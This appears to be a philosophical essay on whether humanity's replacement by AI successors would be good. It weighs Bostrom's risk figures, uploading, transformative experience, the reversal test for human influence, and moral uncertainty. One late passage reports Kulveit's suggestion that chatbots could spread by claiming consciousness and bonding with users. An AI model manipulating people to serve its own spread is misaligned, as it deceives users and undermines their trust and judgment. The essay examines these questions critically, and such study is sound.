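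In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want. Häggström cares about future generations, and the model leaves that concern out. Commenters on LessWrong add that ordinary people want the world to continue and to be one they understand. Bostrom replied there that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on existing people, all things considered, and that he was working out one part of a larger ethical picture. He also thinks governments care mainly about their present citizens. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, which is surely right.

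According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Steven Levy of *Wired* made a similar point to Bostrom, that if AI kills everyone, nobody else will be born. Bostrom said he was asking a different question, about what would be best for people who already exist. The choice of question greatly changes the acceptable risk of launching now instead of never. Suppose humanity would otherwise have the whole of Sagan's future, $5 \times 10^{16}$ years of life, and a successful launch would leave that future intact. The acceptable risk is 97 per cent if only existing people count, but about 0.02 per cent on the total view. If humanity would last only about five more centuries anyway, the total-view figure is about 79 per cent. Both total-view figures would be higher if the superintelligence protected humanity from other dangers.

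Even someone who cares only about existing people may doubt that expected years are the right measure. Bostrom notes that the risk figure in his simple model can also be read as the expected share of people who die. A launch with a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone then scores the same as a launch certain to kill 32 per cent of people while the rest live for centuries. Most people would call the second launch mass murder, although it leaves survivors who could have children. One can reply that the certainty of deaths makes it worse, or that killing people differs from allowing a risky technology. Anyone who gives either reply accepts that something besides the number of years matters.

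The argument also leaves out consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. Bostrom can say that centuries of healthy life are a much better prize than five minutes, but the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. That is a sensible minimum, but a majority still can't give away other people's lives. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

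There may also be other ways to live longer. If ordinary medicine could give people 400 more years without superintelligence, the 97 per cent figure would fall to 71 per cent. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would be a reason to wait longer, though he thinks it has been slow so far.

Häggström mentions that he is 58 and worries about being killed before he is 65. With perhaps 25 years left, he would break even in the personal wager at 97.5 per cent, so on that narrow measure he ought to be more eager than most, but age alone doesn't determine a person's opinion.

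### Whether you would be there at all

Bostrom's figures assume that medicine repairs people's existing bodies, but some people hope to live on as software. According to The Nation, OpenAI's Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that in the "full-on-crazy version" of merging with machines, "we get our brains uploaded into the cloud", and added, "I'd love that." He has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain preserved after death so that it can be uploaded. In the interview in which he hesitated over humanity's survival, Peter Thiel said that he would rather have his body than a program that simulates him.

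Torres agrees with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. Torres argues that a self, unlike a program, can't be copied. If both copies were you and one died, you would be both alive and dead. This shows that you can't be the same person as both copies, but not that you couldn't survive as a single upload that nobody ever copied. One could say that you survive as long as there is only one upload, but then whether you are alive might depend on whether a technician in another building has made a second.

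People who think we are minds usually explain survival by psychological continuity. You remember some of what you did yesterday and still intend much of what you intended then. Yesterday you were linked to the day before in the same way, and overlapping chains of these links connect you to a child whose days you have mostly forgotten. An upload could be linked to you in this way, though an animalist will reply that the organism still dies.

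Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that we shouldn't care so much about whether a future person is us. He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put half into each of two bodies, and that both people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be two people, and there is no reason to say that he is one and not the other, so he hasn't survived. But he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and having both succeed is hardly as bad as death. He concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future is psychologically connected and continuous with you, even if that person isn't you. He thought it didn't matter whether a brain or a machine caused this continuity.

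If Parfit is right, Altman could get what matters from uploading even if the upload isn't Altman. Many people can't accept this when they imagine the details. In another of Parfit's cases, a machine scans you without destroying your body and builds a replica of you on Mars. You then learn that the scan has damaged your heart and you will die within days. You can talk to the replica, who promises to look after your family. Parfit thought that dying while your replica lives on was about as good as ordinary survival. Most people would still be frightened, and Parfit admitted that he sometimes found his own view hard to believe.

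Gradual replacement seems less alarming. Suppose surgeons swap one neuron at a time for an artificial part that does the same job, and the patient stays awake and notices nothing. It is hard to say which operation would kill her. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this kind of gradual change gives the best chance of surviving an upload. But the result could be exactly the same machine that a sudden upload would have produced, so anyone who thinks she survives only the gradual change has to explain why speed matters so much. Parfit also warned against trusting a series of small steps. A long enough series could turn him into someone just like Greta Garbo, and he thought that somewhere in the middle there would be no true answer to whether he was still there.

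Someone who doubts that an upload would be the same person can include that doubt in the personal wager. If the woman with 40 years left thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the upload who gets the thousand years would be her, her expected gain falls to a tenth and she breaks even at a 60 per cent chance of death. If she thinks the chance is below 4 per cent, she should refuse even when the procedure is certain to work. The upload's thousand happy years still count in judging the outcome as a whole, even if someone else lives them.

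### Whether a posthuman life would be good for you

In his 2008 essay *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom argued that it could be very good for a person to become a posthuman, a being who far exceeds any present human in healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity. We already think it good to be healthy, to understand things and to love people, and Bostrom saw no reason why the benefits should stop at the present human maximum. A person could become posthuman gradually and keep her memories and projects, much as a child grows into an adult. He allowed that some changes might be too great for her to survive.

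Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that a life can be good for posthumans without being good for us. He thinks much of what we value, including our relationships with people like ourselves, is tied to being human. He accepts moderate enhancement but thinks very great enhancement would cut us off from what we value. A mother who became a thousand times cleverer than her family might still remember bedtime stories but care about them as little as most adults care about their old toys.

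Bostrom's comparison with childhood is helpful, since adults don't regret growing up just because they have lost interest in their toys. But children can see from the adults around them what they will become, and childhood partly prepares them for it. Nobody has prepared for being posthuman, and a posthuman's approval of the change may only reflect her new preferences. Agar's objection is strongest against a sudden change. If the whole family changes together over two centuries, it is less clear what the mother loses.

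Even an unchanged person might not want to live for ever. Bernard Williams discussed a play about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir and has been 42 years old for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She is bored and cold, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought we have reason to go on living because we have desires that don't depend on assuming we will be alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. He argued that someone with a fixed character would eventually run out of them. If her character kept changing instead, it would be unclear why she should now look forward to the satisfactions of whoever she became.

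Critics answer that people can keep enjoying many pleasures, such as music, food and friends, if they leave enough time in between. Williams's argument is about endless life, and he thought death was usually a misfortune for those who still had things they wanted to do. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is finite, and Makropulos could stop taking the elixir when she had had enough. His argument therefore gives a reason to count the later centuries for less and to make sure that people can choose to die, but little reason to turn down the first extra hundred years.

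### If you expect to be dead first

Someone who expects to die before any of this happens has no place in the outcome to swap with anyone else's, so she may conclude that it doesn't concern her. Scheffler's work on the "afterlife", by which he means other people living on after we die, suggests that it matters to her more than she thinks.

Scheffler's case of the asteroid that strikes thirty days after your death is complicated by the fact that it kills the people you love. He therefore adds another, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everyone has become infertile, and nobody has been born for about 25 years. Everyone now alive will live a normal lifespan, so nobody you know dies early. Scheffler still expects widespread apathy and despair. A researcher might see little point in looking for a cancer cure that was decades away, and Scheffler thinks even music, scholarship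 and ordinary pleasures could lose some of their appeal.

He concludes from this that, in one respect, the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival and that of everyone we love. Everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, and knowing this doesn't stop us from caring about our work. But if we learned that no new people would ever be born, many of us would lose heart. If he is right, a person who counts only the years she will live through leaves out much of what makes those years worth having.

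Three philosophers who replied to his lectures had doubts:

- Susan Wolf thought people might recover from the shock and devote themselves to comforting and caring for each other, which would be worth doing even with nobody to follow. She also questioned whether despair would be reasonable. Humanity will end at some point anyway, and we don't think a boy sensible if he stops doing his homework because the universe will one day fall apart.
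- Harry Frankfurt thought Scheffler exaggerated how much depends on future people. We value friendship and music for their own sake, and they would still be there for the last generation.
- Niko Kolodny pressed Scheffler on the comparison with our own deaths. What we do may depend on others for its point without our caring more about them than about ourselves, just as a shopkeeper may depend on her customers without loving them more than her own life.

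Wolf and Frankfurt seem right that much would still matter to people if they knew humanity would soon end, and Scheffler doesn't claim that everything would stop mattering. Nobody can test his conjecture properly, but the loss would be serious even if it were true only of many people's main projects.

Artificial successors might prevent some of the loss to people's projects, depending on what each project needs. A physicist who wants people to discover the laws of nature might be content if conscious machines finished the job, but successors without cells couldn't benefit from a cancer researcher's work. Someone who keeps up an old religious tradition needs people who will take it as their own, so a machine that performs the rites perfectly just to preserve a record of them wouldn't be enough.

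Human heirs may not preserve what we value either. Our great-grandchildren may find our novels dull and let our languages die, and most people accept this fairly calmly. That fits Shiffrin's suggestion that people would mainly miss the practice of valuing things. Machines that really cared about something might carry on that practice. A man of eighty who had helped to bring up such machines might easily think of them as his heirs, while a neighbour who had hoped only for grandchildren might feel as bereft as if nobody were coming after him.

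## How to judge a change that would also change what you want

The eighty-year-old man who sees machines as his heirs and the neighbour who feels bereft could agree about everything that will happen and still judge it differently, because they want different things. That future might also change what they want. Anyone who relies on her own preferences to judge it should ask where those preferences came from and whether she would still have them once it arrived.

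### Fear of losing a way of life

One researcher who follows AI closely puts the chance that it will cause human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, but that risk accounts for only part of her distress. Even if people survive, she expects to lose much of what she likes about the world, such as writing, explaining things, taking pride in skills, and having friends who can help each other. She doesn't trust whatever replaces these things to be good for us, and she doubts anyone could reverse the change.

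One of her online readers suspected status quo bias, a mistaken preference for how things already are. The reader pointed out that her complaint would read much the same if written about the industrial revolution, yet most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages. Another reader was excited and felt ready for whatever difficulties the new age brought, as long as people didn't die and kept some control.

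The comparison with the industrial revolution is weaker than it looks. People prefer the present partly because they grew up in it and didn't have to live through the transition. A third reader mentioned peasants who assumed their work was safe because people would always need food, then starved after somebody built a factory on their fields. That is much worse than being too old to enjoy new technology. Industrial machines also mostly replaced physical work, so people could move to mental work. If machines replace that too, it isn't clear what people would move to next.

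The researcher replied to the optimists that people are less cheerful about much smaller changes, such as having to move to New York City, when those changes are about to happen. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the cheerful view is the mistaken one. Many people who dread a move are happy after a year in the new city.

### Growth as a value

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel starts from almost the opposite attitude. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he proposes joy, growth and choice as basic values, and by growth he means roughly the appearance of new patterns in the world. Someone with these values needn't be sad that a future is unfamiliar, and might be disappointed if people lived as we do now for another million years.

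Goertzel needs all three values, because growth by itself would count in favour of a civilisation that kept inventing new kinds of torture. Joy counts against the torture, and choice counts against making people grow when they don't want to. A follower of Goertzel therefore has reason to object to Case 2, in which something kills everyone, however much the successors grow afterwards. In a passage that Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the effective accelerationist Guillaume Verdon says the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and he wants to speed this up. This goal sets fewer limits than Goertzel's values, because a process can use a lot of energy without doing anyone any good.

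A woman who loves novelty will probably be happier in a fast-changing world than her brother who hates it, and both their feelings count in judging that world. But her enjoyment doesn't show that change is good for him, or good in itself. If Goertzel thinks growth is good in itself, he needs an argument that could persuade someone who doesn't enjoy it.

You can check whether your temperament is shaping your judgment by imagining that you have the opposite one, just as you can check for self-interest by imagining yourself in someone else's place. If a woman who loves novelty welcomes a future but would call it a disaster if she had her brother's temperament, she is mostly expressing a taste. If the worried researcher tries this, she may find that her fondness for writing is a matter of temperament. But she would still want friends who need her, because people who love change want that too.

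If the disagreement were only about taste, people could go their separate ways. One reader of the researcher's post suggested that we end death and pain first and let everyone work out the rest slowly. But the reader also pointed out that anyone who secretly asked an AI for 20 extra IQ points would get ahead. People who wanted to keep the old life might then have to change to compete.

### Why imagining the future can't settle the choice

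The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks you can't make some of the most important choices well by picturing your life after the change and asking whether you would like it. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), she imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already accepted say that they love it, and that you can't understand what it is like until you do it.

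Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in two ways. It is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is *personally* transformative if it changes her core values or how she sees herself. Trying a new food usually changes a person only in the first way, but having a first child can change her in both.

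Imagination is a poor guide to such a change because we imagine new experiences with the help of old ones. Nobody can adequately describe light blue to someone who has never seen colour. Even if a woman deciding whether to become a vampire could picture that life accurately, she would judge it by her present tastes. Drinking blood disgusts her now, but it wouldn't if she were a vampire. She can't simply trust her vampire friends either, because, as Paul points out, Dracula's bite may have twisted their desires.

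Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, instead of trying to choose the life they would enjoy most. She calls this discovery *revelation*. Someone may want it even if the new life turns out to be hard, and someone else may reasonably prefer to do without it.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks Paul's proposal ignores the problem instead of solving it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he discusses her example of the durian, a fruit that many people love and many others hate. You can discover its taste only by eating it, so choosing to discover the taste has exactly the same outcomes as choosing to eat the fruit. If you care whether it tastes horrible, you still care after Paul has redescribed the choice. She leaves the taste out because you can't know it in advance, but Pettigrew says you could just as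 well leave out everything except the beauty of the outcome.

*Choosing to be changed* adds that a person who chose only for revelation would overlook her moral reasons and her practical identity (roughly, her sense of who she is and what she is committed to). A father of three small children has good reasons to refuse Dracula, whatever being a vampire is like.

Pettigrew would rather treat your future tastes as one more thing you are uncertain about. He had wondered for years whether to adopt a child. Suppose he asks many parents how they value being a parent, on a scale where staying childless scores 0. He finds that 10 per cent give it 10, 60 per cent give it 3, and 30 per cent give it −12. If he expects to be like them, the expected value of adopting is

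$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times (-12) = -0.8,$$

so he should narrowly decide against it. Paul objects that someone who decides like this is letting statistics about other people replace his own point of view. Pettigrew replies that he consults the statistics because they are evidence about what *he* would value.

That is a good answer for parenthood, because there are millions of parents to ask, but nobody has been a posthuman. The first people to become one would be volunteers who already liked the idea, and the change might affect what they said about it afterwards. Even if their reports were accurate, you might not learn much from them about how the change would affect you. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that some people come out of a war much kinder and others much more callous.

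There may also be no single moment of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at someone isn't transformative, and neither is having coffee with them, but a series of such steps can change your life. Case 4, in which people gradually transform themselves, could happen like this. Someone who planned to think hard only before a big step might never notice one.

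A person can want revelation only for herself, so Paul's proposal is of little use to a company whose product would transform everyone.

### When people adjust to what they get

If people go through with the change and are glad they did, they may have found out that it was good, or they may just have got used to it. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get, like the fox in Aesop's fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A woman who has never been allowed to vote may sincerely say that she doesn't want to, but few of us would take this as proof that she is better off without a vote.

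The same doubt applies to the contented people of Case 5, in which humans live in comfort but decide little. Their contentment is evidence that the change was good only to the extent that a bad change would have been less likely to leave them content. Suppose you initially think that a change is as likely to be good as bad, and that 95 per cent of people would approve of it afterwards if it were good.

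- If 30 per cent would approve even of a bad change, then hearing one randomly chosen person approve raises the probability that it was good from 50 to 76 per cent.
- If people adjust so easily that 90 per cent would approve of a bad change, the probability rises only to 51 per cent.

Being sincerely glad of a decision afterwards doesn't necessarily justify it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who won't face that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. Her love will be real, but it doesn't show that she was right not to wait. People in Case 5 might likewise be glad that their ancestors gave up power, because otherwise they and their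 children would never have been born.

Regret isn't a reliable guide either. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh wants to write a novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book a failure. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had. She will regret either choice, so she can't decide by asking which one she would regret.

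But we shouldn't dismiss every preference that has adapted. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Police work would frustrate her now, because it leaves her little room to direct herself. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and she expects the work would come to suit her. If she joined the police and enjoyed it, we would hardly call her enjoyment fake. She knew about the alternative, and she could resign if she changed her mind. People in Case 5 might also know about the alternative, but they couldn't take their power back.

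### Weighing present and later selves

Pettigrew thinks a person facing a choice like Aneri's should treat herself as a group of selves with different values. As he explains in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), your present self makes the decisions now, but a later self will take over. Since your later selves have to live with what you decide, you should give their values some weight, though perhaps you can give your own a bit more. You may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for you.

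For each way things could turn out, his method takes a weighted average of the selves' scores,

$$U = \sum_i \alpha_i U_i,$$

where $U_i$ is the score that self $i$ gives the outcome and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. You then average over the possible outcomes, using your present beliefs about how likely each one is.

Suppose a woman is thinking about becoming a posthuman. Staying as she is scores 0. Her present self scores the posthuman life at −10, and her later self would score it at +30. If the later self has weight $w$ and the present self has the rest, the change scores

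$$-10(1 - w) + 30w = 40w - 10.$$

This is above 0 if $w$ is more than a quarter. With equal weights the change scores +10, so it can be reasonable for her to choose something she doesn't now want.

She can also include the risk that the change goes wrong. Suppose it might instead produce a later self who hates her life and scores it at −50. With equal weights, the good result still scores +10, but the bad result scores −30. She should then go ahead only if she is more than 75 per cent sure of the good result.

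The result depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't say exactly what they should be. Giving every decade of life equal weight, which might seem fair, would leave her present decade with only 1 per cent of the total if the posthuman life lasted 990 years. The change would then be acceptable even if she now scored it at −2,900. Her present horror would hardly count, just as the extra centuries outweighed almost any risk of death in the personal wager.

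A worse problem arises if the change itself makes people approve of it. If the later self's view has any positive weight, the change will pass as long as that self likes it enough. Suppose the present self scores the change at −10 and it passes if the weighted average is above zero. With a weight of 10 per cent, the later self has to score it above 90, and with 1 per cent, above 990. Someone who could increase people's approval at will could make any change pass, including one that turned them into devoted slaves.

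A change in values might happen for ordinary commercial reasons. *The future of values* considers a competitive economy of brain emulations, or uploaded human minds. Other people would want to alter these minds to make them more useful, and many of the alterations might change what the minds value. The altered minds could then be sincerely happy with their new values.

Limiting the strength of approval helps only a little. Pettigrew discusses a rule that scores each self's best outcome 1 and its worst 0, so no self can outweigh the others by having enormous scores. Suppose the woman now scores staying as she is 1 and changing 0, and her later self would do the reverse. The change still passes whenever the later self has more than half the weight, no matter what the change is.

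A judge could instead refuse to count approval if someone changed people's values in order to get it. But she would have to say how this differs from ordinary influence, since parents, teachers and friends change our values too. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew says philosophers have hardly considered what changes in our preferences mean for our autonomy. One of his examples suggests a partial answer, which is to count a change if the person wanted it beforehand. Giang takes everything seriously but would like to enjoy frivolity a little more, so he considers spending more time with a friend who does. But if only changes like this counted, the present self could veto all the others, and there would be little point in giving weight to later selves. So the method can combine the views of selves whose values deserve weight, but someone has to decide which selves those are.

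The method also fits transformation better than replacement. In Case 4, the posthuman may be the woman's later self, and she may owe its values some weight for that reason. That reason doesn't apply in Cases 2 and 3, where the successors aren't anyone's later selves. Pettigrew says, though, that whole societies face a similar problem when they try to shape humanity's far future. A society could give weight to later generations' values, but if its decision determines who will exist, a person-affecting theorist can deny that it owes anything to those who would exist only if it chose the change.

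### Testing for status quo bias

The reader who accused the worried researcher of status quo bias didn't show that she had it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check, starting from evidence that the bias is common. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those who already had very reliable power preferred to keep it, and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58 per cent preferred their own service and 6 per cent chose the very reliable one.

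Bostrom and Ord wrote mainly about making people more intelligent, but their test can also apply to how much influence humans have. Suppose humans make 70 of every 100 important decisions and machines make the rest.

1. Ask whether it would be bad if humans made slightly fewer, say 65. Suppose someone says yes.
2. Ask whether it would be bad if they made slightly more, say 75.
3. If she says yes again, ask why 70 should happen to be the best number.
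4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that when something can vary over a wide range, it would be a coincidence if its present level were better than the levels on either side. But someone who wants people to take back some decisions from machines passes at the second step, because she thinks humans already have too little influence and so isn't defending the present amount.

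Someone who does defend the present amount can still answer the third question. Bostrom and Ord discuss several kinds of answer:

- **Adaptation.** Evolution may have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart. This is a weak defence of 70, because nothing has had time to adapt to powerful AI.
- **Transition costs.** The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better, because switching is expensive. Retraining people to make decisions, or to stop making them, would be expensive too. But these costs end, and a real improvement would continue.
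- **Risk.** A small change could have a low chance of great harm. Bostrom and Ord reply that it could also have unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of australopithecines, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music.

The argument from risk seems to be the best of these defences of human influence. People who give AI too little power can give it more later, but they may be unable to take back power they have already given. The australopithecines would also have had reason to ask whether anyone they recognised as one of their own would be there to enjoy the music.

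Someone who would keep things as they are because change is difficult or risky can try a second test. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison gets into the water and makes everyone slightly less intelligent. Doctors restore people's intelligence with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally unless somebody stops it. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. So higher intelligence seems good, and it seems the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

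The table applies this double reversal test to human influence, in both directions. The numbers show how many of 100 important decisions humans make.

| Stage | Testing less human influence | Testing more human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 70 |
| Something upsets the balance | A fault shuts down old machines: 80 | Machines take over more tasks: 60 |
| People restore it | They give ten decisions to a new AI: 70 | A law returns ten decisions to people: 70 |
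| The disturbance ends | The old machines work again: 60 | The machines withdraw from those tasks: 80 |
| Question | Should people switch off the new AI to get back to 70? | Should people repeal the law to get back to 70? |

Someone who would leave the new AI running has some reason to think machines should make more decisions even if no fault occurs, and someone who would keep the law has some reason to think people should make more. A person who gives both answers seems to think that 60 and 80 are both better than 70. That is odd, and she may just dislike undoing whatever is already in place.

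The test is weaker here than it is for intelligence. Poisoning the water would be absurd, but a person might sensibly switch off the new AI because she wants people to make those decisions. If she would also keep the law, her answers are consistent and show that she values human influence, not just the status quo.

Both tests also work best for small changes. Bostrom and Ord say that the reversal test gives less definite verdicts on very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a best point. Going from 70 decisions to none is a very large change, so a person can fail the test for the move from 70 to 65 and still have good reason to oppose a complete handover.

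Being attached to something that exists isn't always a bias. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which wouldn't be irrational. But they reply that someone making an ethical judgment has to do more than report what she likes, though she should consider how people will feel about a change. That reply works against someone who says only that she is used to human influence, but not against Cohen's conservatism, which doesn't depend on thinking that the existing thing is better than its replacement.

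### Why replacement appeals to some people

Bostrom and Ord note that people who defend the status quo could accuse enthusiasts of the opposite bias, a bias in favour of the new. Kulveit suggests where such a bias might come from. He thinks successionism might spread, whether or not it is true, mainly because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. They could resolve this conflict by stopping, or by deciding that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. They could also decide that replacing humanity would be good, which would let them see themselves as heroes for building AI.

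Successionism can comfort other people too. Someone who is sad that machines will outdo her at everything she is proud of may feel better if she thinks of them as humanity's children, and someone who dreads a catastrophe may find it easier to bear if she calls it a new beginning. Successionism also spares people from feeling that they are on the wrong side of history. The last few centuries have encouraged the belief that new technology usually makes life better, and successionism fits that belief.

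This explanation is plausible, but Kulveit doesn't offer a survey or an experiment to support it. One of his readers thought many successionists had never felt fear or sadness about AI, because they had always assumed progress was good. Another complained that he was explaining away his opponents' views before answering them, and said someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. They too can see themselves as heroes, and their friends may admire them for worrying. Kulveit agreed that he had somewhat similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom.

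Neither explanation could show that the belief is false. A man may believe his house is safe from floods because he can't afford to move, but the house may still be on a hill. To find out, we have to check where the house is. Similarly, Shiller's case for replacing ourselves with happier beings is no weaker if an AI engineer likes it because it eases his conscience. We still have to ask whether the beings would be conscious and whether we should make way for them.

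How someone came to hold a belief affects how much we should trust their word for it. If a man would call his house safe wherever it stood, his saying so is no evidence about the flood risk. If people who build AI would find reasons to welcome any effect it had, the fact that many of them welcome humanity's replacement is little evidence that it would be good. A critic's opposition is also little evidence if he would have hated any new technology.

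An AI that argued for or against replacing humanity might be doing so because of pressures that shape what chatbots say. Kulveit thinks that chatbots can get people to help them spread by claiming to be conscious and forming close bonds with their users. Companies, however, want their chatbots to seem harmless and often tell them to deny being conscious. People would therefore have to judge the AI's arguments without relying on its sincerity.

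Kulveit thinks successionism is false, and he gives direct arguments against it in an appendix. He says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then write as if this supported the kind we are likely to get if nobody prevents it. He would rather people became much wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand anything over. One reader replied that a wiser humanity *might* want almost anything, so the mere possibility shouldn't influence what we do now. Another thought that people improve far too slowly compared with AI for us to wait. Asking why these readers wanted to believe their replies can't show whether the replies are right.

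## Reaching a verdict when ethical views disagree

Someone can be honest about her motives and still not know which ethical view is right. She may suspect that extinction is bad only if the process is bad, and also that a future of happy machines would be a great gain. She still has to judge a proposal, and she can start by setting out what each view implies about each case.

### The six cases side by side

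The table compares each case with a future in which humans go on flourishing and stay in charge. In the last column, the judge gives extra weight to humans.

| Case | Equivalence | Total | Pro-extinctionist | Partial to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All killed, no welfare after | Worse: eight billion early deaths | Worse: all later welfare lost too | Worse while it happens, better afterwards | Worse: the deaths, and no more humans |
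| 2. All killed, successors flourish | Worse: the same deaths | Better, if successors have more welfare than we would | Worse: the deaths, then more beings who can suffer | Worse: the deaths, and no more humans |
| 3. No more children, successors flourish | Neutral: harms nobody | Better, if successors have more welfare than we would | Worse: more beings who can suffer | Worse: no more humans |
| 4. Gradual transformation | Neutral, if people choose freely and survive | Better, if the altered lives go better | Neutral, unless suffering rises or falls | Worse if the loyalty is to the species, neutral if it is to the people |
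| 5. Comfort without influence | Neutral: no extinction to judge | Neutral, unless losing self-government lowers welfare | Neutral: humans still exist | Worse: humans lose control |
| 6. Pushed aside and poor | Worse: poverty harms people | Worse, unless machines gain enough welfare | Worse: more suffering | Worse: humans lose control and grow poor |

Case 6 is worse in every column unless the machines' welfare makes up for the poverty, and Case 2 is worse in three of the four. People who agree about little else can therefore work together to prevent both. They disagree most about Cases 3, 4 and 5, where nobody has to die early.

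The pro-extinctionist column combines people who want humanity to end for different reasons. Someone who wants this because life involves suffering has the same objection to successors who can suffer, especially if they spread across the galaxy and greatly outnumber us, so she should prefer machines that feel nothing. But someone who wants humans gone for the sake of other animals might welcome Case 3. In the 80,000 Hours interview by Qureshi and Wiblin, Andreas Mogensen pointed out that AIs don't need to eat, so factory farming would disappear with us. He was less sure about wild animals, because AIs with strange values might not care what happened to them.

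### Following the likeliest view

Suppose a woman is judging Case 3, in which people freely stop having children and flourishing successors take over. Her credence in a view is how likely she thinks it is to be right, from 0 to 1. It is 0.3 for the equivalence view, 0.2 for the total view, 0.4 for partiality to humans and 0.1 for pro-extinctionism.

The simplest method is to act on the most likely view and ignore the rest. She would then oppose Case 3, because partiality to humans has the highest credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes two objections to this method. It can be reckless, as when someone who is 49 per cent sure that an animal matters morally does it massive harm for a tiny human benefit. The answer also depends on how she sorts her views. Half of her 0.4 credence in partiality might go to the idea that humans are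 like a family, and half to Johann Frick's idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake. If she counts these as two views with 0.2 each, the equivalence view becomes the most likely and Case 3 becomes neutral, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

Some philosophers think the woman shouldn't adjust for her moral doubts. Elizabeth Harman argues that if what we ought to do depended on our moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and Harman thinks it doesn't. She may be right about blame, but the woman still needs some way to decide while she doesn't know which principles are true.

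### Adding up expected scores

She can instead score the outcome on each view, multiply each score by her credence in that view, and add up the results. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it. The scores below are invented, and a future in which humans continue to flourish is scored 0.

| View | Credence | Score for Case 3 | Credence × score |
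|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.2 | +100 | +20 |
| Partial to humans | 0.4 | −40 | −16 |
| Pro-extinctionist | 0.1 | −20 | −2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | **+2** |

The sum slightly favours Case 3, even though she thinks the total view is probably wrong. The stakes are highest under the total view, and this method counts stakes as well as likelihood.

Nobody making a real proposal could promise that the successors would flourish. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they have no welfare, which scores −100 on the total view because all later welfare is lost. The total view's score falls to

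$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times (-100) = 60,$$

and the sum falls to 12 − 16 − 2 = −6. A 5 per cent chance would have been enough to bring it to zero. This assumes that the other scores stay the same, although a pro-extinctionist who objects to suffering would be relieved if the successors felt nothing. If she scored that result at +20, the sum would be −5.2.

The 20 per cent reflects doubt about ethics as well as about machines. Mogensen argues that a being with real desires might have welfare without being conscious. He also imagines a conscious creature fixed to the sea floor, whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness, and doubts that what happens to it matters morally. So an engineer who knew everything about how the successors worked might still not know what number to use.

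### Whether the scores can be compared

The sum treats the total view's 100 and the partial view's −40 as amounts of the same thing, but the first measures welfare and the second measures something like the loss of one's own kind. Someone who holds the total view would rank the outcomes in the same order whether its score were 50, 100 or 1,000, yet the woman's original sum would be −8 at 50 and +182 at 1,000. If there is no reason to choose one of these scores over the others, her +2 is meaningless.

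One way to find a common scale is to look for something that both views value equally. They might agree, for example, on how bad it is for one person to lose a healthy year of life, and every score could then be expressed in healthy years. But if the human future is as long as Carl Sagan estimated, the total view's scores would be far too large for any ordinary degree of partiality to outweigh. The method also fails for views that don't assign amounts to wrongs. A view that simply forbids killing doesn't imply that one killing is as bad as the loss of some number of healthy years.

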